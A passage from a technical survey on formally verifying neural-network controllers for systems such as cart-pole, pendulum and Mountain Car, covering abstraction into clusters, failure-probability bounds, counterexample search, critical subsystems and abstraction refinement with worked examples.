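With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper bound is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0, it allows outputs up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds because fewer ReLU nodes remain undecided.

Boxes that straddle a switching boundary fail both tests no matter how many times MOSAIC halves them, so MOSAIC stops halving them at a chosen precision. For the edges to be conservative, a verifier must assume that any action it has not ruled out in these boxes is possible.

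### Bounding the probability of failure

Bacci and Parker designed MOSAIC for controllers whose actions can fail to execute as intended. A fault model lists the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. For example, a push might not happen, or it might happen twice. With such faults, almost any controller may fail eventually, so MOSAIC bounds the probability of failure within k steps.

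The finite model is a Markov decision process. In each of its states there are one or more choices, and each choice gives probabilities for the next state. MOSAIC uses the choices to represent uncertainty about where in the cluster the system is. It splits a cluster C into parts in which the controller's action is constant, and each part becomes a choice. The probabilities come only from the fault model. Let Bₖ(C) be the bound on failure within k steps. It is 1 if C contains an unsafe state, and B₀(C) is 0 otherwise. For k ≥ 1 and a cluster without unsafe states:

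Bₖ(C) = maxⱼ Σ_w p(w) · Bₖ₋₁(C_{j,w})

Here p(w) is the probability of outcome w for the action in part j, and C_{j,w} is a box that contains every state that can follow part j under that outcome.

For example, suppose the controller pushes left in half of a cluster and right in the other half, and every push has a 20% chance of happening twice. Both outcomes of a left push are safe, but a double push to the right causes a failure. The probability of failure at the next step is therefore 0 for a left push and 0.2 for a right push. MOSAIC assigns the maximum, 0.2, to the whole cluster, although the states in the left-pushing half cannot fail at that step.

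Bacci and Parker prove, again by induction, that the true probability of failure within k steps from any state in C is at most Bₖ(C). The true risk of a state in part j is the weighted average of the risks of its next states. Each of those risks is at most the bound for the box that contains the next state, and the maximum over all parts is at least as large as the average for part j.

Treating position as a choice avoids the error that a count-based model makes with the object moving through one-metre clusters. Staying in a cluster and leaving it are separate choices, and the bound uses the more dangerous one. If the equations of motion and the fault model are correct, MOSAIC's bound cannot be too low, whereas the count-based estimates of Nie and colleagues can be.

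The bounds take a lot of computation. MOSAIC keeps each new box as a new abstract state instead of rounding it out to a fixed grid. This avoids one source of error, but the number of boxes grows with every step. In 2020, Bacci and Parker tested it on cart-pole and on a pendulum that the controller tries to hold upright, with a 20% chance that each push happens twice. On a desktop computer with four cores, they reached a horizon of seven steps, which is 0.14 seconds of cart-pole at the standard time step. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 abstract states at first and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and it took roughly 50 minutes. Cart-pole had up to 75,000 abstract states and took about 30 minutes.

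For some starting regions of the pendulum, the bound was exactly zero, so the controller cannot fail from there within seven steps, even with misfires. Elsewhere, a high bound may reflect a real danger or boxes that are too large.

### Training the controller on clusters

An engineer can avoid bounding the network's output by making the action constant on every cluster. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do this during training. They divide the states into grid boxes and give the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. In Mountain Car, a position of 0.19 and a speed of 0.01 might fall in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. The network then receives 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02 as its input for every state in the box, so it always chooses the same action there.

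The verifier runs the network once for each box without analysing its weights, so the difficulty of the proof does not depend on the size of the network. To bound the motion, it adds the smallest possible change in each variable to the lower end of the box and the largest to the upper end. It widens the result if there are disturbances, then connects the box to every grid box that the result touches. In an illustration with the Mountain Car box above, the next positions range from 0.11 to 0.39 and the next speeds from 0.015 to 0.025, which gives four edges.

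The proof applies to the deployed controller as long as that controller also rounds each state to its box. However, coarse boxes can make the controller perform worse. Jin and colleagues found that average reward depended on box size in Mountain Car and cart-pole, while the pendulum controller performed about equally well with all three sizes they tried. With sufficiently fine boxes, the final rewards were similar to those of ordinary training.

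The verification ran on a 32-core workstation, with a limit of 10 million boxes per search. For a pendulum that starts almost upright and at rest, proving that it always stays within 90 degrees of vertical took about 1,100 boxes and 2 seconds. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 in the angular velocity at every step, the proof took about 10,000 boxes and 16 seconds. Proving that the car reaches the top in Mountain Car took 1.3 million boxes and 1,154 seconds.

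The cart-pole search hit the limit after about four hours, and a search on a platoon of four cars hit it after six. Neither found a violation. Jin and colleagues call these properties partially verified, but each graph still had unexplored boxes, so the induction for unlimited time does not apply. The search explores the graph in order of distance from the start, so a partial result can at most guarantee safety for a limited number of steps.

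For cart-pole, they completed a proof after relaxing the limit on the pole's lean from π/15 radians (12 degrees) to 0.22 radians (about 12.6 degrees). With the relaxed limit, one of the finer grids gave a full proof with 510,000 boxes in 793 seconds, and an even finer grid took only 350,000 boxes and 456 seconds. Smaller boxes can lead to a smaller graph because the overestimates shrink and the search spreads to fewer places. The comparison is not exact, though, because each grid also requires training a new controller. Trainify, a later method, repeats the training with finer boxes when verification fails.

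### Extracting a controller from a trained network

Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, start with a network already trained in the usual way. They divide the states into equal boxes and assign one action to each box. To choose the action, they pick five random states in the box and run the network on each. If the network has a continuous output, such as a force, the box gets the average of the five outputs. If the network chooses from a list of actions, the box gets the most common one, provided at least four of the five states agree. Otherwise they draw five new states.

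Near a switching boundary, the action chosen for a box can depend on chance. If the network pushes left in exactly half of the box and right in the other half, the probability that at least four of five sampled states agree is 12/32, or 37.5%. The procedure therefore keeps drawing until one of the two pushes happens to get that majority. A controller that repeated the draw at run time might push the other way, so the proof holds only if the controller stores the action that the verifier used.

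The verifier builds the graph outwards from an initial box. It takes a box from a queue, determines its action, and computes the minimum and maximum of each variable after one step. It rounds these values outwards to grid lines, adds an edge from the current box to every box within those bounds, and puts any new boxes in the queue. If a condition such as "the angle is negative" holds in only part of a box, the verifier replaces the box with two copies, one for each case, and gives both the same edges. A box with m undecided conditions becomes 2ᵐ copies. The model checker Spot then searches the finished graph.

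Jin and colleagues reported these results in 2022:

| System | Property | Boxes | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Speed above 0.01 at position 0.2 | 1.2 million | 2,687 s | Proved |
| Mountain Car | Car eventually passes position 0.5 | 1.2 million | 2,691 s | Proved |
| Pendulum | Angle stays within 90 degrees | 728 | 5 s | Proved |
| Pendulum | After a negative angle, angular velocity eventually becomes positive | 728 | 6 s | Not proved |
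| Tora | All four variables stay between −2 and 2 | 1 million (limit) | 2,731 s | Guaranteed for 24 steps |
| Four-car platoon | No collisions | 9,721 | 154 s | Proved |

The Mountain Car proofs cover a single initial box, with positions from −0.5 to −0.4999 and speeds from 0 to 0.0001. The standard simulator starts the car at rest anywhere between −0.6 and −0.4, which spans 2,000 boxes of this width. Covering all of them would probably take much less than 2,000 times the computation, since runs from neighbouring boxes pass through many of the same places, but this was not tested.

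The number of boxes stays manageable when the system visits only a small part of its state space. Mountain Car has about 25 million boxes of this size, and the graph contained about 5% of them. The platoon has seven variables, yet fewer than 10,000 boxes were reachable. Jin and colleagues suggest that small reachable regions can make the method immune to an explosion in the number of states, but their results for Tora, a cart on springs with a rotating arm, show that this depends on the system. Tora's graph reached the limit of a million boxes after 24 steps, so the result doesn't cover later steps.

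### What the extracted proof covers

All of these proofs apply to the extracted controller, not the original network, and their actions can differ inside any box. Suppose the network pushes left in 90% of a box and right in the remaining 10%. Five random states from the box all miss the smaller region with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the box is still assigned a left push if one of the five falls in that region. The verifier then computes edges only for the left push. If the network's right push leads to a failure, the graph may not contain that path.

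Jin and colleagues compared the average rewards of the two controllers over 500 episodes and found them similar, with the extracted controller slightly better on Mountain Car and Tora. This makes the extracted controller a plausible replacement for the original network, but the proof applies only to the extracted controller, so an engineer who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy that controller. The decision trees of Bastani and colleagues have the same limitation. Verifying the original network with the same grid would require a method like MOSAIC's to find every action that the network can take in each box.

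### Added paths and liveness

The pendulum property that Jin and colleagues could not prove in 2022 is a liveness property, and a similar one failed in the 2021 study. They attributed both failures to the overestimated edges. Some boxes had an edge to a box with negative angular velocity that the real pendulum may never reach. If a path in the graph can stay among such boxes forever, the model checker reports a violation.

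Liveness proofs are especially vulnerable to edges from a cluster to itself. Such a self-loop can be real, as with the object that spends two steps in each cluster, but in the graph it also allows the system to stay forever. Peper and colleagues remove a self-loop if they can prove that every run leaves the cluster within a fixed number of steps. They start with R₀ = C and repeatedly compute:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∩ Box(F(Rₖ))

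Box(F(Rₖ)) is a box that contains every state reachable from Rₖ in one step. Any run that has stayed in C for k steps must be in Rₖ, so if some Rₖ is empty, no run can stay in C that long, and the self-loop on C can be removed. In the Mountain Car test with boxes, removing these self-loops raised the share of good clusters verified from 83.6% to 89.5%.

Removing a self-loop does not affect a safety proof for unlimited time, because the same clusters remain reachable. It can invalidate the proof of a property with a deadline, because a real run may take several steps in a cluster that the graph now passes through in one step.

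### One successor for each cluster

A graph can also have exactly one edge from each cluster if the verifier accepts a margin of error. This approach relaxes bisimulation, which requires exact matches between the model and the real system. Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, choose a representative state rᵢ for each cluster. The cluster's only successor is the one that contains F(rᵢ), and g(i) is the number of that successor. In the simplest version, each representative also has a radius εᵢ, and three conditions must hold for every state s in the region:

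- d(s, rᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for at least one i.
- If d(s, rᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, then d(F(s), r_{g(i)}) ≤ ε_{g(i)}.
- Each εᵢ is no larger than a limit that the user sets for that part of the state space.

By the second condition, a run that starts within the radius of one representative stays within the radius of each later representative on the path. A verifier can therefore prove safety by checking that every representative on the path is farther from the unsafe set than its own radius. For example, if a representative has the pole leaning 9 degrees and its radius allows an error of 2 degrees, the real pole leans at most 11 degrees, within the 12-degree limit.

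"Multi-resolution" means that the permitted error can vary from place to place. Coppola and colleagues illustrate this with a system that doubles its state at each step, between 1 and 16. Eight clusters are enough if the permitted error grows from 0.5 at the lower end to 3 at 13, whereas a uniform error would have to be 0.5 everywhere, which requires 32 clusters.

Their algorithm first runs k-means on pairs (s, F(s)), so the clusters reflect where each state goes as well as where it is. The representatives are the state parts of the resulting centres, and the clusters are their Voronoi cells. A solver then looks for a set of enlarged cells that satisfies the conditions at the recorded states. If none exists, the algorithm splits the cell that caused the problem, along with all the cells that lead to it. Otherwise, a second solver query checks the conditions for every state in the region.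 If the query finds a state that violates them, the algorithm adds that state to the data and tries again. It accepts the model only when the solver confirms that no such state exists.

On a linear example from earlier research, the method produced 171 clusters in about 17 seconds, compared with 400 for a uniform grid. On another linear system with a uniform error of 0.1, it produced 1,431 clusters in 93 seconds. An earlier algorithm by Tazaki and colleagues produced only 491 clusters for that system but took 148 seconds.

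Coppola and colleagues also prove that a suitable finite model exists for any permitted error if the system meets two conditions. First, two runs that start close together must stay close, with a bound on the distance between them that shrinks to zero as their starting distance does. Second, either all runs must converge to a stable resting point or all runs must leave the region within a fixed time. The first condition implies that F is continuous, so the theorem does not cover a cart-pole controller that switches abruptly between left and right pushes.

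A network that outputs a continuously varying force could satisfy the condition, but the solver would have to handle the network as well as the equations of motion. Coppola and colleagues did not test this. All their benchmark systems had two variables and no neural network, and the solver's checks already took most of the running time. They report that the solver is usually fast only on polynomial equations with fewer than about six to eight variables and degree below four.

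## Searching the cluster graph for a path to failure

Once the clusters and edges are built, the verifier can search the graph for a path to failure. If the edges have probabilities, a single path is rarely enough to show a violation, so the verifier usually has to collect several paths or a subgraph.

### Forward search

Breadth-first search explores the graph outwards from the initial clusters:

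```
put every initial cluster in a queue and mark it as seen
while the queue is not empty:
    take the first cluster C from the queue
    if C is unsafe:
        follow the stored parents back from C and return the path
    for each edge from C to a cluster D:
        if D is not marked as seen:
            mark D as seen, store C as its parent,
            and add D to the end of the queue
return "no failure path"
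```

Each cluster enters the queue at most once and the search follows each edge at most once, so the running time for a graph with N clusters and E edges is proportional to N + E. A cart-pole grid with 20,736 boxes and 16 edges per box has 331,776 edges, which an ordinary computer can search in well under a second. Computing the edges takes much longer. Jin and colleagues found that building each graph took far more time than searching it with Spot. They built each graph outwards from the initial cluster, which limits this work to the clusters reachable from it.

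The search returns a shortest failure path because it removes clusters in order of increasing distance from the start, so no unsafe cluster is closer than the first one it removes. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before backing up, has the same running time but may return a much longer path.

If the edges are conservative, the length of the shortest failure path is a lower bound on the number of steps to failure, even when the path is spurious, because any real run that fails at step t matches a failure path with t edges. If the shortest failure path for cart-pole has 30 edges, the controller cannot fail before step 30, or 0.6 seconds at the standard time step. The bound is not guaranteed if the verifier has removed self-loops.

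### Backward search

A verifier can also start from the unsafe clusters and follow the edges in reverse until it reaches an initial cluster or finds no new ones. This backward search takes less computation than forward search when fewer clusters can lead to failure than can be reached from the start. For example, if a car may start anywhere on a long road with one dangerous junction, backward search covers only the approach to the junction, while forward search covers nearly the whole road. In cart-pole, by contrast, forward search may visit few clusters because the pole starts almost upright and a good controller keeps it there. Backward search from the 12-degree limit would visit many steep leans that the controller never allows.

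Finding the predecessors of a cluster is also harder than finding its successors. The verifier would have to work backwards through the equations of motion and the neural network to find every state that leads into the cluster. The usual alternative is to compute the forward edges of all clusters and reverse them. For the Mountain Car grid of Jin and colleagues, that would mean processing about 20 times as many boxes as their forward search reached.

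Backward search is most useful when the full graph already exists, especially if the engineer wants to compare several initial sets. If the search continues until it finds no new clusters, it identifies every cluster with a path to failure. If the edges are also conservative, every start state outside those clusters is safe.

### Properties about the order of events

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, can express requirements that involve more than a set of forbidden states. Its operator G means "at every step from now on", and F means "now or at some later step". The liveness property that Jin and colleagues tested on the pendulum is:

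G(θ < 0 → F(ω > 0))

In words, whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity must be positive then or later. The verifier negates this formula to describe the violations:

F(θ < 0 and G(ω ≤ 0))

It then converts the negated formula into an automaton, a small graph whose moves depend on which conditions hold at each step. This automaton has two states, "waiting" and "stuck". It starts in "waiting" and may stay there at any step. When θ < 0 and ω ≤ 0, it may move to "stuck", where it can remain only as long as ω ≤ 0. A run violates the original property if the automaton can stay in "stuck" forever.

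The verifier compares the automaton with the controller by building a product graph. Each node (C, q) pairs a cluster C with an automaton state q. An edge goes from (C, q) to (D, q′) if the cluster graph has an edge from C to D and the conditions in D allow the automaton to move from q to q′. The initial nodes are the pairs (C, q) where a run can start in C and the conditions in C allow the automaton to move from its initial state to q. The pendulum graph had 728 boxes, so its product with this two-state automaton has at most 1,456 nodes.

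A violation is now an infinite path through the product that visits an accepting state, here "stuck", infinitely often. Because the product is finite, such a path exists exactly when the search can reach a loop containing an accepting state. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, describe these counterexamples as lassos, each made up of a loop and a path leading to it. LTL model checkers often find them with nested depth-first search, in which one search finds accepting states and another looks for a path from each back to itself. Together, the two searches take time proportional to the size of the product.

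For a property with a deadline, such as "the rate rises within 50 steps", the automaton can count steps and enter a failure state if the deadline passes without a rise. The product has roughly 50 times as many nodes as the cluster graph, but breadth-first search is enough to check it.

If the edges are conservative and every cluster has definite labels, each real run matches a path in the product. So if the product has no accepting loop, the property holds. A loop that the search finds may still be spurious.

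### When one path is not enough

In a Markov chain, every edge has a probability and the probabilities of the edges leaving each cluster add up to 1. The following chain has a start cluster, two intermediate clusters A and B, and two clusters where runs end:

| From | To A | To B | To Fail | To Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

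Multiplying the probabilities along each path to Fail gives:

- Start → A → Fail: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Start → B → Fail: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- Start → A → B → Fail: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03

The total failure probability is 0.22, so the chain violates the requirement that it be at most 0.2. The two most probable paths add up to only 0.19, so the counterexample has to contain all three. If the limit were 0.15, the first two would be enough.

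When a requirement says that the probability of failure must be at most p, a counterexample is a set of failure paths whose total probability exceeds p (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009, *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*). Each path ends at its first unsafe cluster. Otherwise one path could be the beginning of another, and the sum would count some runs twice.

Finding the most probable path is a shortest-path problem in which an edge with probability P has length −ln P. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable one. In the example, the three paths have lengths 2.30, 2.41 and 3.51. Dijkstra's algorithm applies because no probability is greater than 1, so no length is negative. It works like breadth-first search but always takes the cluster with the smallest total length next. The most probable path may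 have many edges, since ten edges with probability 0.99 each give a path with probability 0.90, which is more probable than a single edge with probability 0.5.

Han and colleagues then use algorithms that list paths from shortest to longest, stopping when their total probability exceeds p. This gives the fewest paths that can exceed p and, among sets of that size, the largest total probability. If failure must occur within h steps, they can find the most probable path in time proportional to h times the number of edges.

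The number of paths needed can become impractically large when the system often stays in the same cluster. Consider a start cluster where each step has a 0.99 probability of staying, 0.005 of failing and 0.005 of ending safely. The failure probability is 0.5, but showing that it exceeds 0.49 takes 390 paths, which differ only in how long they stay. Refuting "less than 0.5" would take infinitely many. Han and colleagues prove that a finite set is always enough to refute "at most p", but in their experiments on a leader-election protocol, the sets grew double-exponentially with the protocol's parameters. They used regular expressions to shorten the description, which in this example would replace the whole list with "stay any number of times, then fail".

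*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) points out that many paths in such sets have very low probability and that others are so similar that they add little information.

### Minimal critical subsystems

A verifier can return a critical subsystem instead of a list of paths. This is a part of the graph in which the probability of reaching failure already exceeds p. The cluster with the self-loop and its edge to failure replace all 390 paths. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.15, removing A leaves a failure probability of 0.09 and removing B leaves 0.10, so the smallest critical subsystem contains both.

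Mixed-integer linear programming can find the smallest subsystem. It optimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Let x_C be 1 if the subsystem includes cluster C and 0 otherwise, and let q_C be a lower estimate of the probability of reaching failure from C inside the subsystem. The program minimizes the sum of all x_C subject to:

- q_Start > p and q_Fail = 1
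- q_C ≤ x_C for every other cluster C
- q_C ≤ Σ_D P(C, D) · q_D for every other cluster C

Leaving out a cluster forces its q_C to zero, so paths through it contribute nothing. Graphs with loops need further constraints, because clusters in a loop could otherwise support each other's estimates without reaching failure.

*High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2013) adapts this approach to find the smallest set of commands in a model's source code that causes a violation. An engineer can then look for the error in a few lines of the model instead of thousands of states. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) proves that finding a minimal subsystem is NP-complete even for Markov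 chains without loops. It also develops faster linear-programming heuristics that look for small subsystems but do not guarantee the smallest. *SWITSS* (2020) presents a tool for computing small subsystems.

Funke and colleagues also describe certificates that let someone check a probability bound without trusting the software that computed it. To certify that failure has a probability of at most p, the verifier supplies a number z_C for each cluster, with z_Fail = 1, z_Safe = 0 and z_Start ≤ p. At every other cluster, the numbers must satisfy:

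z_C ≥ Σ_D P(C, D) · z_D

In the three-path example, z_B = 0.3, z_A = 0.3 and z_Start = 0.25 satisfy these conditions. For Start, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24. These values certify a bound of 0.25, and the exact probability is 0.22. The argument requires every run to end in Fail or Safe with probability 1. Standard preprocessing of the graph can ensure this.

### Choices and uncertain probabilities

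If a model has several choices in each cluster, as MOSAIC's does, the verifier first finds the choices that maximize the failure probability. Fixing these choices reduces the model to a Markov chain, so the path methods apply.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the pair's earlier work to controllers that choose actions at random. The probability of each action can vary within a cluster, so they gave every edge an interval of probabilities. Suppose a left push has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and a right push between 0.2 and 0.4. If the later risk of failure is at most 0.1 after a left push and 0.5 after a right push, the overall risk is at most 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. They split clusters until the intervals were narrow enough, then calculated an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps.

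In the 2022 experiments, a desktop computer with a three-hour limit could handle 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for car following and 6 for a pendulum. For one set of starting positions, the upper bound on the ball's failure probability was 0.63 with rectangular clusters but 0 with octagonal ones. The true probability was therefore 0, and the 0.63 was entirely overestimation. A path or subsystem from such a model may also be spurious, even if its calculated probability exceeds the allowed limit.

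### Training on counterexamples

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) also uses probabilistic counterexamples, but to reduce the number of failures while the controller is training. The controller starts without a model of its environment and discovers unsafe states only by entering them. The probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state must be at most λ.

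The algorithm draws boxes around the unsafe states that the agent has visited. The boxes must contain all of these states but may also contain some of the visited safe states, at most 5% in three of the four experiments and 15% in the other. The algorithm looks for the fewest boxes that meet these conditions and uses their boundaries to divide the state space into clusters. If the agent later finds an unsafe state in a safe cluster, the algorithm splits that cluster.

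To keep the graph small, the algorithm merges two neighbouring clusters with the same label if, for each action, they have nearly the same probabilities of moving to safe and unsafe clusters. It repeats this until no pairs qualify. This tends to leave large clusters far from danger and smaller ones near it.

This abstraction, which Ji and Filieri call conservative, is conservative only in how it treats visited unsafe states. The algorithm assumes that unexplored regions are safe and estimates edge probabilities from observed frequencies. The graph is built from sampled transitions, so it cannot prove that the agent is safe.

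A statistical test tracks the failure rate during training. If there is strong enough evidence that the failure probability exceeds λ, training in the environment pauses and the algorithm updates the graph. A mixed-integer program then selects a small critical subsystem with one action in each cluster, favouring actions with high Q-values because the agent is more likely to choose them. Forbidding some of the selected transitions and solving again produces a different counterexample.

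The method turns each counterexample into a small simulation. Starting from the initial state, the simulator takes the action selected for the current cluster and draws the next cluster from the estimated probabilities. It then finds a recorded transition between those two clusters and gives the agent that transition as training data. The agent receives a penalty when it reaches an unsafe cluster, which lowers the Q-values of the actions that led there. Training in the real environment then resumes.

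Successive transitions in a simulation can come from different recorded runs, so the full sequence may be impossible in the real system. This would seriously weaken a claimed proof of failure. In training, it may lead to a penalty for a safe action, but the agent can still try that action later.

Ji and Filieri tested the method on four navigation tasks in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning on the two discrete tasks and with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, on the two continuous ones. The discrete tasks also included LCRL, an earlier method that changes the rewards to encourage behaviour satisfying an LTL formula. The safety rates are averages over ten runs:

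| Task | Original states | Clusters | λ | Standard learning | LCRL | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.572 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.339 | 0.401 | 0.443 |
| HybridGrid | Infinite | 41 | 0.20 | 0.548 | – | 0.687 |
| MarsRover | Infinite | 149 | 0.20 | 0.681 | – | 0.775 |

The abstract reports that safety violations fell by an average of 40.3% compared with standard learning and 29.1% compared with LCRL. These percentages match the average relative increases in the safety rate, not the reductions in violations. If the failure rate is one minus the safety rate, violations fell by about 29% and 19% on average.

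All the safety rates in the table are below the required 0.8 (0.65 for FrozenLake). They summarize performance during training, including before the agent had discovered the hazards, so they do not measure the safety of the final controllers. Ji and Filieri report that in DiscreteGrid their method passed the required rate much sooner than the others and needed no more simulated training after the first 1,000 episodes.

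Rewards were slightly higher than with standard learning in three tasks, but fell from 0.947 to 0.86 in MarsRover. The added computation was modest. On a laptop, solving the optimization problems took an average of 0.08 seconds in DiscreteGrid, with about 6 counterexamples per simulated training phase, and 3.87 seconds in MarsRover, with about 21. All four tasks take place on two-dimensional maps, so these times are weak evidence of how long the method would take on systems with many state variables.

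Ji and Filieri also argue that the method eventually finds a controller that earns the maximum reward and meets the safety requirement, if one exists. They assume the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that lead to failure. They also rely on a convergence result for Q-learning in finite systems, which does not cover the neural networks used in the continuous tasks. If every controller with the maximum reward is unsafe, the agent may still learn one of them.

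Le and colleagues (2025) instead use model checking to look for failures in a controller that has already finished training.

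## Checking a failure path and refining the clusters

The verifier checks whether a failure path is spurious by following the real system along it, one cluster at a time. If no run can complete the path, it is spurious, and the test shows which cluster to split.

### The path test

Let the path be C₀ → C₁ → … → Cₙ, where C₀ contains initial states and Cₙ contains unsafe ones. The verifier takes the initial states in C₀, moves them forward one step with the closed-loop map F, keeps those that land in C₁, and continues in the same way:

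R₀ = S₀ ∩ C₀, and Rᵢ₊₁ = F(Rᵢ) ∩ Cᵢ₊₁

By induction, Rᵢ contains exactly the states that a real run can occupy at step i after passing through C₀ to Cᵢ in order. The path is therefore real if Rₙ contains an unsafe state, and spurious otherwise. Usually one of the sets becomes empty before step n.

Suppose Rⱼ is the last non-empty set. No state in Rⱼ moves to Cⱼ₊₁, yet the graph has an edge from Cⱼ to Cⱼ₊₁. The edge may exist because other states in Cⱼ, which no run reaches along this path, move to Cⱼ₊₁. The verifier can then split Cⱼ to separate those states from Rⱼ. If no state in Cⱼ moves to Cⱼ₊₁, the edge comes from an overestimate of where the states in Cⱼ can move, and a tighter calculation of the step removes it without a split.

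Computing the sets exactly often takes too much computation, so a verifier may over-approximate F(Rᵢ). An empty set then still proves that the path is spurious, but a non-empty set does not prove that it is real, so the verifier needs an actual run to confirm a failure. It can look for one by simulating from states in R₀, or by giving a solver one copy of the network for each step. The solver query has the same exponential worst case as any check of many decisions at once, but the path confines each step to one cluster, which lets the solver rule out many ReLU cases.

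### A worked example

An example system has one variable and follows x′ = x + u, where the controller chooses u from the current x. A round bracket excludes the endpoint, so [4, 7) contains 4 but not 7.

| Current x | Action u | Next x |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 4) | +1 | [1, 5) |
| [4, 5) | +1 | [5, 6) |
| [5, 6) | −1 | [4, 5) |
| [6, 7) | +2 | [8, 9) |
| [7, 8) | −1 | [6, 7) |
| 8 to 10 | −1 | 7 to 9 |

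Runs start with x between 4 and 4.5, and any x of 8 or more is unsafe. The four clusters are [0, 4), [4, 7), [7, 8) and an unsafe cluster from 8 to 10. Because x always stays between 0 and 10, the graph needs no outer cluster.

All the initial states lie in [4, 7). This cluster has an edge to itself and, because of the states from 6 upwards, an edge to the unsafe cluster. The search therefore returns a failure path with one edge. The path test gives:

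- R₀ = [4, 4.5]
- F(R₀) = [5, 5.5]
- R₁ = ∅, because no state in [5, 5.5] is in the unsafe cluster

The path is spurious. Runs can start only in [4, 4.5], but the edge comes from states in [6, 7) in the same cluster.

The verifier now splits [4, 7) at 6. The states in [4, 5) move to [5, 6) and those in [5, 6) move to [4, 5), so the only outgoing edge of the new cluster [4, 6) is a self-loop. This cluster is an invariant that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, so the controller is safe for all time, even though the neighbouring cluster [6, 7) still has an edge to the unsafe one.

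If runs may start anywhere from 4 to 6.01, an actual run can follow the original failure path. The next states are [4, 6) and [8, 8.01], and those in [8, 8.01] are unsafe. One counterexample starts at x = 6 and reaches 8 in one step. Only about 0.5% of the start interval leads to this failure, so there is about a 61% chance that 100 random starts would all miss it.

### The refinement loop

Repeating the search, the test and the split gives the following algorithm:

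```
build the clusters and their conservative edges
repeat:
    search the graph for a failure path
    if there is none, return "safe"
    compute R0, R1, R2, ... along the path
    if a real run follows the path to an unsafe state:
        return "unsafe" and that run
    find the last non-empty set Rj
    split Cj to separate Rj from the states that move to C(j+1),
        or tighten the edge if there are no such states
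    recompute the edges into and out of the changed clusters
```

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues described this kind of loop in 2000 and called it counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. The verifier can reuse work from earlier rounds. For example, if a cluster had no edge to D before it was split, neither of its parts needs one.

### Choosing where to split

In the worked example, any cut above 4.5 and up to 6 separates the initial states from those that cause the failure edge, but the choice of cut affects how many rounds the proof takes. A cut at 5 produces the clusters [4, 5) and [5, 7), and the search finds a new failure path through both. The path test gives [4, 4.5], then [5, 5.5], then an empty set, so the verifier must also split [5, 7). Cutting it at 6 completes the proof, one round later than if the first cut had been at 6.

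The verifier can find the better cut by working backwards from the failure. Under the action +2, the next state is unsafe if x + 2 ≥ 8, or x ≥ 6. This condition on the current state is the weakest precondition of the unsafe condition. For longer paths, the verifier substitutes the equations of motion again at each earlier step. The conditions can become complicated, particularly if they have to include the network's choice of action.

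Halving a cluster requires no analysis of the path. However, halving it along each of n variables produces 2ⁿ parts, which is 16 for cart-pole and 1,024 for a system with ten variables. Halving along only one or two variables produces fewer parts, but the verifier then has to choose the variables.

### Why the loop may never end

Halving fails on the worked example no matter how often the verifier repeats it. Every cut inside [4, 7) lies at 4 + 3k/2ᵐ for whole numbers k and m. Neither 5 nor 6 has this form, because 1/3 and 2/3 cannot be written with a power of two as the denominator. The cluster that contains 5 therefore always contains states just below 5. Those states move to states just below 6, which share a cluster with 6, and 6 moves to 8. A real run from 4 reaches 5, so the graph always has a failure path through the cluster that contains 5 and the one that contains 6. Each such path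 is spurious, so the verifier keeps refining forever, even though a single cut at a different point would prove the system safe.

If the original system has finitely many states, a loop that separates at least two states in each round must stop, at the latest when every state has its own cluster. With a continuous system, the loop may never stop. Better cuts help in many cases but cannot solve the problem in general. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. This means that no algorithm can give a correct and definite answer for every such system.

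### Policy predicate abstraction

Policy predicate abstraction applies the loop to a fixed neural network, with clusters defined by predicates such as "x ≥ 6". *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced the method with predicates supplied by hand. *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2022) then derived the predicates from spurious paths.

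The method addresses planning problems with bounded integer variables. To decide whether there is an edge from one cluster to another, a solver searches for a state in the first cluster where the network chooses a given action and that action can lead to the second. The solver's example is called the edge's witness. Since the search covers every state in the first cluster, the edges are conservative.

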